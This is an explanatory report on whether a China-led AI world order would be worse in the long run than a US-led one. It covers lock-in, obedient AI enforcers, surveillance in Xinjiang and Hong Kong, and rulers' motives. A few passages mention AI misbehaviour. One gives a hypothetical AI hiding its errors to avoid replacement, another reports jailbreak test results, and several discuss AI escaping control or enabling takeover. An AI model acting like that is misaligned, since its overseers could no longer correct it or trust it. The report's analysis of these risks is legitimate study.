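# Would a China-led AI order be worse in the long run than a US-led one?

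## The question and its terms

The United States and China have most of the leading AI laboratories, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. American writing on AI policy mostly assumes that the world is better off if the United States stays ahead. The usual reasons concern the next few years, such as cyberattacks, the military balance, and whose products other countries buy. Over the longer term, if one of these two states came to shape the world through its AI and held that position for centuries, how much would the future depend on which state it was?

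An AI order is a lasting arrangement of world power in which one state sets the main rules because it leads in advanced AI. The nearest precedent is the trade and currency system of the 1940s, which the United States largely wrote because it had so much of the world's industry and gold. People in this debate usually compare such orders by their long-run value, meaning how good the whole future is, counting everyone who will live in it. By that measure, a future with a ruinous war followed by ten thousand good years is better than one with a calm century followed by ten thousand bad years.

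### How the question arose

The argument took its present form in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expected it to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when better sensors and guided weapons let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition dead.

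He also thought that a dictator with such a lead could make his rule permanent. This is called lock-in, meaning that a regime or set of values can persist indefinitely because nothing can change it. In his example, a police force of obedient robots never mutinies, which removes a common cause of a regime's fall. His view of an American victor rested more on hope than on argument. He granted that anyone would find the power hard to resist, and hoped that his country could "rely on the wisdom of the Framers", the men who wrote its constitution.

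LessWrong is a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. In an early thread there, *About the US vs. China argument*, someone asked whether anybody had made the case that the Americans were the good guys. One participant thought the two countries should be compared on foreign policy, and said that people who live far from both are more likely to be hit by American bombs than Chinese ones.

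In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) put the question in the form that lasted. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG the US government, and AGI artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual job a person can.) Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, accepted for argument's sake what Aschenbrenner and the heads of two laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, seemed to assume, which was that such an AI would serve the national interest of a great power. The post asked for any written justification for preferring America's AI, and raised the questions of what it would mean for a machine to be aligned with the American Constitution or with Confucianism, and what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. It was a one-minute read and drew 87 comments.

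Six months later, the forum writer OscarD attempted a full answer in *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* (2025) and favored a US-led order for a less familiar reason. OscarD thought that most people might live fairly well under the Party, but that such a future would lack moral reflection. This is the process by which people revise their values through argument, experience and new knowledge, as the British did when they turned against the slave trade.

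OscarD's way of counting implies that if the future holds trillions of people, the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans in this century makes up very little of the total, which many readers will dislike. OscarD also counts only welfare, and concedes that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake will find the Party's future considerably worse. Some of the disagreement about China and AI is about whether democracy and human rights matter apart from their effect on welfare.

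In 2026 the two camps moved further apart. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, restated the case for an American lead. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to hold back. Three weeks after *2028* appeared, an essayist on LessWrong who had started with the usual view concluded that China was not going to win and that things would not be much worse if it did.

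### An AI that does as it is told

All of this assumes that the AI is aligned, which here means that it does what the people controlling it intend, whether or not their intentions are good. A system that searches a billion phone records and correctly identifies every critic of the government is aligned if its owners asked for that. Misaligned AI pursues aims its controllers did not intend and cannot correct. The same system would be misaligned if it began hiding its errors to avoid being replaced and its engineers could not train it to stop.

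Assuming that a superintelligence would be aligned is a large assumption, because nobody knows how to guarantee it. The purpose is to set aside the separate question of which country is more likely to build safe AI. People often confuse the two questions. Jackson Wagner, commenting on Tomás B.'s post, distinguished what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence from whether their laboratories would produce an aligned one. Wagner thought the question about laboratories should come first, and that China did badly on it.

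Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. On the other hand, a ruling party that fears rival centres of power might be quicker to shut down an AI system it could not control.

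None of this is evidence about how either government would use an AI that obeyed it. Someone can consistently believe that China is more dangerous as a developer of AI and that the two governments would be about equally bad if they controlled it. If the AI escapes control altogether, it no longer matters much which country built it.

### Who gives the orders

"China" and "America" are imprecise names for whoever an obedient AI would obey. In this report, "the Party" means the Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled the mainland since 1949, as distinct from the Chinese state, people or culture. A censor who deletes a post about the Tiananmen killings is carrying out Party policy, which is little evidence of what Chinese people would choose. OscarD compares the mainland with Taiwan, which shares its cultural heritage but built democratic institutions and does much better on liberalism and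 pluralism. This suggests that the problem is the system of government rather than "Chinese values".

On the American side, too, an administration should be distinguished from the constitutional system. An administration is a president and that president's appointees, who serve for four or eight years. The constitutional system, which includes elections, courts, Congress, the states and a free press, outlasts them. Which matters more depends on timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, and the current presidential term runs to January 2029. If that forecast is right, the current administration would be making the decisions, and the constitutional system would matter only to the extent that it could stop the administration.

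People often make the mistake of comparing the American people, or their founding documents, with the leaders of China. When one commenter in the 2025 thread pointed out that another had done this, the reply was that the comparison is fair because the habits of the people restrain the leader in a free society but not under one-party rule. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if that restraint would survive an AI that lets a leader manage without the people's cooperation, and that is uncertain.

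### Two meanings of "led"

A state might lead an AI order by dominating the world, with a decisive strategic advantage that would let it disarm or coerce anyone. Or it might have the largest say over rules and technology. Its companies would supply the models other countries rely on and its officials would write the standards, while rival powers kept their armies, nuclear weapons and their own AI.

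Aschenbrenner has domination in mind, while Anthropic mostly means influence. Anthropic describes a contest with no finish line, in which the leader shapes "values, rules, and norms". It sees four fronts in this contest: how capable a country's models are, how widely its own economy uses them, how far it spreads them abroad, and how politically stable it remains through the upheaval.

Much more is at stake under domination than when one country has only the largest say. If the Party had the largest say, a government in Africa or Latin America might find that the cheap models in its ministries blocked discussion of Taiwan's independence and came bundled with tools for watching its citizens. That would be bad, but the citizens could still elect someone who bought a different product. Under domination, there would be no other seller and no outside power that could bring change. Lock-in of the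 whole world requires domination, or something that grows into it, so most of the possible difference in long-run value arises under domination.

The Party could lock in its rule at home without leading the world in AI, since an obedient model some months behind the best might be enough. In that case, 1.4 billion people would live under a permanent regime whichever country led. The difference between the two orders would then be smaller than the total harm of Party rule, because some of that harm would occur in both.

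The real choices may be narrower still. In the same comments, Erich Grunewald doubted that anyone ever chooses between AGI in America and AGI in China. He thought the choice was more like whether America has AGI with China six to 12 months behind or three to six months behind.

### The competition in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI by several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from an American developer. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

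For a few weeks in July that picture looked out of date. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models on a test of front-end coding, prompting headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did less well on other tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one general ranking as newer American models appeared, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

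Reports of near-parity measure the gap in performance scores rather than in months, so a 3% gap and a seven-month gap can both be true of the same two models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's April figure of a 2.7% gap between each country's top models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3% in October and calls that the lowest on record, which seems inconsistent with the lower April figure.

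Chips are the main reason to expect the gap to grow. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Chinese trade press has the same worry. 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先*, from December, tries to explain why American models had pulled ahead again and adds that AI now helps build its own successors. China's strength is its number of competitive labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

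A seven-month lead is more than enough for influence. It would allow domination only if AI went from human-level to vastly superhuman within a few months, which Aschenbrenner thinks plausible. Based on current performance, a China-led order is therefore less likely than a US-led one, but this doesn't tell us how bad it would be.

### Two answers, and what would decide between them

The permanence claim is that if the Party became dominant through AI, it would suppress freedom permanently. Past tyrannies depended on soldiers, clerks and informers, who could refuse to cooperate, and their rulers eventually died, leaving successors who could change course. Obedient AI would do the work without those people. On this view, the Party's censorship, its surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and its actions in Hong Kong show how it would use such AI. The claim assumes that the Party would carry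 on roughly as it does now, without becoming crueller, and that nothing could stop it. It also assumes that power in America would stay divided enough for somebody to undo the country's mistakes, even if America is not good.

The similarity view is that the long-run future would be about equally valuable whether China or the US led, provided the AI was aligned. People hold this view for different reasons. Some are hopeful about the Chinese Communist Party because they think a ruler nobody could overthrow would have little reason to police opinion. OscarD, who rejects the similarity view, finds this partly plausible. Others are pessimistic about the US. A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* took the fear of Party rule seriously but did not expect an all-powerful US government "to look pretty either". Still others expect values to converge as people under any regime grow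 richer and learn more. These reasons are independent, so evidence that a secure Party would relax is not evidence that an American president would abuse the same power.

If the identity of the winner matters to the far future, it has to matter by some route. The candidates are:

- repression, or whether a victor with nothing left to fear would still control what people say and do;
- doctrine, meaning what each government says its power is for, and how far it would act on that;
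- institutions, which might or might not still bind whoever commands the AI;
- distribution of the new wealth, above all to foreigners, since nearly four people in five are neither Chinese nor American;
- trained values, the political opinions that developers put into their models and that could outlast the developers;
- moral change, or whether people could go on revising their ideas of right and wrong.

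The routes may not all favour the same country. One participant in the 2025 thread expected the Party to share the gains from AI more fairly than America would, and rated that at least a hundred times more important than free speech.

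## Why a Chinese lead might end freedom for good

For the Party to end freedom everywhere and permanently, five things would have to happen:

1. A lead in AI turns into military and economic dominance.
2. AI replaces the soldiers, police and censors whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
3. AI surveillance finds opposition before it can organise.
4. AI keeps the regime's aims intact when one leader succeeds another.
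5. No outside rival remains to show people an alternative or put pressure on the regime.

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 17%. That chance should be higher because the steps aren't independent. For example, an AI able to run a police force could probably also read everyone's messages.

### Who makes the argument

Aschenbrenner gives the most complete version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, where he argues that faster weapons research could lead to a dictator whom nobody can remove. He admits that he does "not know the intentions of the CCP" and infers them from its record. He says he values freedom because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so wants a society that can find and correct its mistakes. By that reasoning, permanent rule would be bad even if the ruler's values looked good at the time.

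Anthropic argues more narrowly in its May paper that powerful AI could let authoritarian governments repress people without human enforcers. The company wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It asks readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks without human help. The Party would then have had such a model first and could have used it against American infrastructure.

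Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about this three times this year. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* warned of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" and put the Party first on a list of those who might create one. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slowing AI development and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but said American companies should give up no more than their lead over projects tied to the Party. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and supported both safety talks with China and continued export controls. Amodei's view of the Party therefore determines how much caution he will accept at home.

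Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and sells the kind of system this argument is about, and its customers include American defence and intelligence agencies. Amodei lists AI companies among the dangers, below governments, and admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say. Aschenbrenner later started a fund that invests in AI. These interests are a reason to check the argument's steps rather than trust the people who know the technology best, though they don't make the argument wrong.

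### From a lead to dominance

A lead of a few months in chatbots would not by itself let a country conquer others. But Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of tireless researchers, fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade while robot factories built the weapons. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious obstacle, because a country about to lose everything can threaten to destroy the winner too. But he thinks better sensors would find the submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage the launchers, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

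Amodei is less sure and says only that nobody can count on nuclear deterrence to hold. He adds that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country, in which case there might never be a clear moment when a nuclear threat made sense.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, disputes this step. He quotes Amodei's September claim that Party-linked projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones, and calls it more asserted than demonstrated. One of his complaints is that nobody defines a "lead". The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, hospitals and phones. Bauschard thinks a lead should mean a specific gap that one side can exploit, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems can neither detect nor recover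 from. The gap would also have to outlast the next model release, so Kimi K3's summer near the top of the rankings would not count.

Bauschard also objects that national power depends on much more than the quality of a country's AI models. A drone needs minerals, electricity, a factory, a supply chain and a military unit that knows how to use it. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence can design the factories too. But existing factories would have to build the first robot factories, and China has more of them. Aschenbrenner also notes that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If industry matters as much as Bauschard says, a small lead in models would be worth more to China than to the United States, so his objection helps the sceptic less than it seems to.

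For China in particular, dominance is the weakest part of the case, because China would still have to take the lead. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the Soviet missile lead that American politicians warned about in the late 1950s, which turned out not to exist. The United States has the advantage in chips. Amodei also reports that AI has advanced much faster since about this summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. This may help the United States, which is currently ahead, to extend its lead.

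An overwhelming American lead also carries a risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

### Police who never refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had brought in thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and local hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some of the militiamen stayed at home rather than face their neighbours. The local commanders, who couldn't get a clear order from Berlin, let the march go past. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

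Something similar happened in Moscow in August 1991, when hardliners who wanted to save the Soviet Union detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. They planned to have the KGB's Alpha unit storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. Alpha's officers refused, some tank crews changed sides, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

Refusals like these spread, because a soldier who doubts that the others will shoot has a reason to refuse too, and a commander who thinks the regime may fall doesn't want to have given the order. An obedient machine wouldn't refuse because it knew people in the crowd or expected the regime to fall. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

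Human refusal to carry out orders can be a weak check on the Party. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. The Party jailed him and found another commander, and the army went in. The regime has since lasted 37 years with human soldiers and police. If refusal rarely stops the Party, automating the police might make little difference in China.

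Over a long enough period, more reliable enforcers would make a large difference. Suppose a regime faces one serious crisis every 25 years and its enforcers stay loyal enough for it to survive 95% of the time. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 13%. If automated enforcers raised its chance of surviving each crisis to 99.9%, its chance of lasting that long would be about 96%. Even slightly unreliable human enforcers make permanent rule unlikely, because the regime has to survive every crisis.

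People would still have to give the machines orders, however, and those people could turn against one another, so Aschenbrenner seems to go too far in expecting obedient robots to end the risk of coups. A security chief who gained control of the command system would need far fewer accomplices than the Moscow plotters did. But such a coup would only replace one ruler with another, leaving the public no freer.

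### Finding opposition early

Governments have always had more informers' reports and intercepted letters than anyone could read. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could read all of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government on any issue, including people who never said so outright. It could also detect pockets of disloyalty as they form. Aschenbrenner adds that AI could make lie detection nearly perfect, and that a ruler could use it on his own officials too.

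Nobody has built such a system, but there is good evidence about a cruder one. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied how local governments in China used facial recognition. It combined news reports of unrest, police purchasing records and the software that Chinese AI companies registered with the government. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*. In the three months after an incident, the local police bought noticeably more facial recognition, along with the high-resolution cameras it needs.

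It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most equipment where they expect the most trouble. The economists got round this by using the weather, which can make protests more likely but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Where the police had already built up more facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest. AI bought by other government offices had no such effect, so the result probably isn't just because some places are richer or more modern.

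Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, a small but real case of machines replacing enforcers. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company selling the technology was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression helped pay for better AI, some of which the police could then buy.

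Beraja and colleagues say they can't directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest, and they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI yet. The cameras didn't prevent protests in November 2022, when crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against the Covid lockdowns. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. Facial recognition can identify people at a protest, but a system that could read their messages to friends the week before might keep them from turning up at all. The Party would then learn that a policy was failing only if it had the system report complaints as well as suppress them. Anthropic says the Party has already combined cameras, biometric records and intercepted messages in Xinjiang.

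### When the ruler dies

The American economist Bryan Caplan wrote about permanent tyranny before modern AI existed, in a chapter called *The totalitarian threat*. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he starts from the fact that the worst regimes of the last century didn't last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to fairly normal lives. Hitler had ruled Germany for less than 13 years when it lost the Second World War. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

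He answers that succession was the main problem. In a later Econlib post (2010), he blames the Soviet collapse on a generation of half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev, and thinks another Stalin would have kept power by killing a few million people. Xi Jinping seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to leaked accounts of a 2012 speech, Xi told officials that when the Soviet party fell, nobody had been man enough to resist.

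Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technology would be anything that solved the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could solve it. A government could train an AI to understand its aims in detail and keep identical copies in many places. People forget and reinterpret what their founders wanted, but error-correcting codes can repair a damaged digital file exactly. If one working system began to depart from the government's aims, the others could compare it with the original and reset it. The government could consult a stored copy about unforeseen cases, much as if a dead founder could still answer questions. The paper concludes that an institution built this way could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no stronger power opposed it.

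Even if AI could preserve a regime's aims permanently, a ruler would have to want that. The Party has changed its aims a great deal. In the 1960s it persecuted people for having owned businesses, and since 2001 it has let business owners join. Later leaders know that an AI that faithfully preserved Mao's aims would have blocked the reforms that made China rich. On the other hand, a leader who thinks about his reputation will remember that Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and may want an AI that stops his successors from doing the same to him.

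Another, simpler solution is to keep the ruler alive longer. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it also slowed ageing, a leader might stay in office long past the age at which his predecessors died.

### A world without rivals

Caplan thought tyrannies faced a dilemma as long as free countries existed. A regime that shut out the rest of the world would fall behind its rivals, but one that let its future leaders travel and study abroad would expose them to ideas that weakened their faith in the regime. Most East Germans could see on West German television how much better people lived there. Caplan considered a world government the greatest political danger because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its subjects would have no other country to compare it with.

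Aligned AI might remove this dilemma even if the rivals survived. A country whose machines did world-class research wouldn't have to send students to Boston or let its engineers read foreign websites. One family has ruled North Korea for three generations beside a rich and free neighbour, but staying closed has kept the country terribly poor. With AI, a country might stay closed and still grow rich. Amodei describes a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have strong AI, none can defeat the others, and each represses its own people, who have no AI to resist with. The Party would then rule China permanently without having conquered anyone, but people elsewhere might still be free.

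Freedom would end everywhere only if the Party wanted to control the rest of the world too. Amodei concedes that the most likely victims of the Party's AI are the Chinese people themselves, and *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls it strange to use this as a reason to build weapons for the American government. A government that is brutal at home may still be cautious abroad. But a regime that fears foreign ideas has a motive to interfere with the countries they come from, and a decisive strategic advantage would make that much easier.

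Estimates of the danger from before the current AI boom were fairly low. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That figure covers every possible tyrant, not just the Chinese Communist Party. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem somewhat below the charity's top priorities because the path to it includes several unlikely steps. AI makes several of those steps more likely, so Caplan's 5% is probably too low for a world with superintelligence.

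### Would it be different for America?

Nothing in this argument is specific to China except who gets the lead. Robots that obeyed a president would be no more likely to refuse an order than robots that obeyed a general secretary. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the general point in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that if an AI can take over, anyone who can control that AI can take over too.

The people who warn about China partly accept this. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most serious danger, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the usual safeguards. For example, he thinks the American government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then work out the loyalties of most citizens.

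Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons. But Caplan warned in 2008 that turning to world government to control catastrophic risks could prepare the way for totalitarianism. A United States strong enough to enforce such rules on everyone would also have no outside rival.

Defenders of the permanence claim can reply that AI would lock in whichever regime was in power, and that the two regimes are very different. China would lock in one-party rule, censorship and the absence of competitive elections, while the United States would lock in elections, which would still let it change almost everything else. Aschenbrenner wants this kind of error correction. The reply is good, and it means that the case against a Chinese lead depends less on the technology than on the condition of each government at the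 time of lock-in.

Those governments may not be the ones we know. Bauschard's third objection is that Amodei imagines a technical revolution without a political one. Part of the objection is that Amodei fears AI will escape control but treats it as obedient whenever China comes up. Assuming aligned AI removes that inconsistency, but the rest of the objection still applies. The Party has about 100 million members, and a leader needs many of them to run the country. Once machines did that work, he could ignore them, and AI might preserve the rule of his own household rather than the Party's. An American administration that had just disarmed every rival and automated its army might not much resemble constitutional government either. Nobody outside China's leadership has the legal power to stop such a change while it is happening, whereas in the United States, Congress, the courts and the states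 do, as long as the people with the weapons still obey them.

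## Whether a ruler with no rivals would still repress

A government with the power to repress people forever might not want to use it. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander considers whether Xi Jinping would put people in camps if he controlled a technological singularity, a burst of AI-driven progress that fits thousands of years of advances into a few years. He argues that Xi put the Uyghurs in camps "because he was afraid they would revolt against Chinese rule". Nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a singularity, so Xi would have no reason to build camps.

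Alexander adds that there would be little left to fight over. Anyone who wanted a private utopia could ask the AI to build one in an empty star system, and the ruler would lose nothing by allowing it. He thinks only a sadist would spoil such a future. He admits that this exception "is doing a lot of work", but he thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be decent enough. He also thinks a sudden singularity would probably escape control, so he wouldn't risk human survival to decide which of them won. In a later post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he wrote that the more important AI is, the more it matters that "the free world get it first", which seems hard to reconcile with his 2023 argument.

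The argument depends on rulers repressing people only to stay in power or because they enjoy cruelty, but some do it out of conviction. The Spanish Inquisition questioned converts from Judaism about whether they lit their stoves on Saturdays. Few of these people could have threatened the crown, and the inquisitors thought they were saving souls. A ruler with that motive wouldn't stop once his throne was safe.

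AI would also make repression cheaper. Today a government that wants to suppress something has to pay for police and prisons, and it loses the work of the people it locks up. Superintelligence would remove most of these costs along with, if Alexander is right, most of what a ruler gains from repression. Whether a ruler represses could then depend on even a mild preference. A leader who slightly disliked minarets might leave them alone if removing them took ten thousand policemen, but have them all taken down if it took only one instruction to an AI.

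If a government represses people only to keep power, it should do so less as the danger eases, and it should leave harmless beliefs and habits alone. Both tests are hard to apply. When a government represses people and no attack follows, either the danger has passed or the repression is working. Frightened officials may also sincerely believe that a harmless habit, such as wearing a beard, is a sign of danger.

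### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in China's far west, had about 11.6 million Uyghurs in 2020, most of them Muslim. Beijing describes its policy there as counter-terrorism, and there had been real attacks. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and in March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, in another province. The government began its "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang that May. In speeches that year, which later leaked, Xi told officials to show "absolutely no mercy" but rejected proposals to eliminate Islam in China. Alexander is probably right that the repression began out of fear.

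The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), studied what followed, using Chinese laws and statistics, leaked files, satellite images and 40 interviews. It found that officials began sending people to camps in large numbers in April 2017, 18 months before regional law allowed it. Beijing calls the camps vocational training centres and says people could leave whenever they liked. None of the 26 former inmates OHCHR interviewed had been free to leave, and two-thirds described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. OHCHR concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity, which China denies.

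Nobody outside the government knows how many people it detained. In 2018 a UN committee noted estimates from tens of thousands to over a million. Beijing replied that it couldn't give a number because people were "continuously coming and going". Leaked police files from Konasheher county, which cover almost everyone who lived there, suggest that about 12.5% of adults from ethnic minorities were in some form of detention in 2018. If that share held for all Uyghurs, the total would be about a million, but it may have been lower outside the heavily policed south, where Konasheher is. OHCHR wouldn't endorse any total and said only that the camps held a substantial proportion of the region's Muslim minorities.

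Repression in Xinjiang grew even though, by Beijing's own account, the danger had declined. Beijing says the region has had no terrorist incidents since 2016, and the mass detentions began the following spring. Officials would answer that the detentions prevented attacks. They also say that every "trainee" in the camps had "graduated" by the end of 2019, and foreign reporters who visited in 2021 saw fewer checkpoints and less razor wire, as Alexander would predict. But prisons had taken over part of the camps' role. In 2017 Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more, over ten times as many as the year before. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) couldn't tell how many of these sentences were for terrorism or extremism. It also found that the laws behind the camps were still in force in 2022.

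Fear is a weaker explanation for what officials chose to punish. Local authorities handed out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, which included big beards on young men and suddenly giving up smoking and drinking. A leaked spreadsheet from Karakax county gives the reasons for detaining 311 people. Some had worn a veil or had too many children, and some had applied for a passport and then not left the country. (Alexander's private utopias depend on a ruler who lets people leave.) Former inmates told OHCHR that they had to take two-hour shifts at night to make sure their cellmates didn't pray. Frightened police might use signs like beards and veils to guess who was dangerous, and so lock up thousands of harmless people by mistake, but that doesn't explain why they would stop people from praying in a locked cell, where they aren't a danger to anybody.

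The policy also extended to family life. Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half in two years, from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019. In 2018 its doctors carried out 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. Beijing attributes the fall in births to urbanisation and modern life. The rules also changed in 2017, when the region stopped allowing Uyghur couples one more child than Han couples and tripled the fines for exceeding the limit. But undermining family planning also counted as a sign of extremism, and some women told OHCHR that officials had forced them to have abortions or contraceptive devices.

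In 2023 three UN experts expressed concern about reports that Xinjiang had greatly expanded its boarding schools, which separate Uyghur children from their families and teach them almost entirely in Mandarin. Beijing says that local schools still have to teach minority languages up to eighth grade. Even the boarding schools could come from fear that the children will grow up to rebel. If so, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might let them go home. But one stated purpose of Xinjiang's rules on extremism, to "make religion more Chinese", has nothing to do with revolt. With superintelligence, the Party could pursue that aim much further than it does now.

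### Hong Kong, churches and video games

Hong Kong fits Alexander's account well at first. In 2019 huge crowds marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland, and some protesters broke into the legislature. Police arrested about 10,000 people. Most never faced charges, and a commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is wrong to say they were all sent to secret prisons. Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, and the protests ended.

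Controls in Hong Kong kept tightening after the street protests ended. In 2021 Beijing changed the election rules so that only approved "patriots" could stand, and in 2024 the city passed a second security law. The city's largest opposition party voted to dissolve itself in December 2025. For 30 years Hong Kong had allowed a candlelit vigil every June for the people killed around Tiananmen Square. The vigil never came close to threatening the Party, but the police have stopped it every year since 2020.

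Elsewhere in China, "Sinicization" means making religions conform to Chinese culture and the Party's ideology. The Hui are Chinese-speaking Muslims with no separatist movement, so they make a good comparison with the Uyghurs. Officials have removed domes and minarets from Hui mosques too. In Zhejiang province, officials took down crosses from more than a thousand churches between 2014 and 2016, including churches registered with the state. The Party has reasons to fear organised religion, which helped bring down communism in Poland. But removing a church's cross doesn't make its congregation any less organised, and it probably makes them angrier.

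The same commenter who worried about Xinjiang in the 2025 thread also pointed to Xi's dislike of "decadent" entertainment such as boy bands and video games, and to his advice that young people should "eat bitterness" because hardship builds character. In 2021 regulators limited under-18s to three hours of online games in a normal week and told broadcasters to stop showing men they considered effeminate. The Party might have some reason to fear pop stars' fan clubs, which can organise people, but a 15-year-old playing a video game doesn't threaten it. The gaming limit is trivial compared with Xinjiang, and many parents in democracies would like the same rule. But it shows that the Party controls how people live for reasons other than its own survival, and AI would make such controls very easy to enforce.

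Alexander's argument doesn't cover the possibility that the Party might use AI to "enforce party loyalty and automate ideological conformity", and might find that AI did this better than people. A reader raised this in a comment on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, the LessWrong essay from June 2026, and the essayist agreed that it was a weak spot.

### What surveillance did to arrests

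The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that surveillance makes a dictator more likely to arrest his opponents, although a ruler who can see everything might need to arrest fewer people. Xu tested this theory in China. In the theory, people hide their opinions, so a dictator can't tell committed opponents from people who only grumble. He therefore spends money on things that everyone gets, such as clinics and pensions, to keep the grumblers from joining the opponents. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

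China's police built a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, in stages. The first stage connected databases of residents to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005 and about 280 hadn't, which let Xu compare how spending changed in the two groups from 1994 to 2007. Counties where it was finished went on to spend 4% to 12% more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly than elsewhere, and the shortfall was bigger than the extra money for security.

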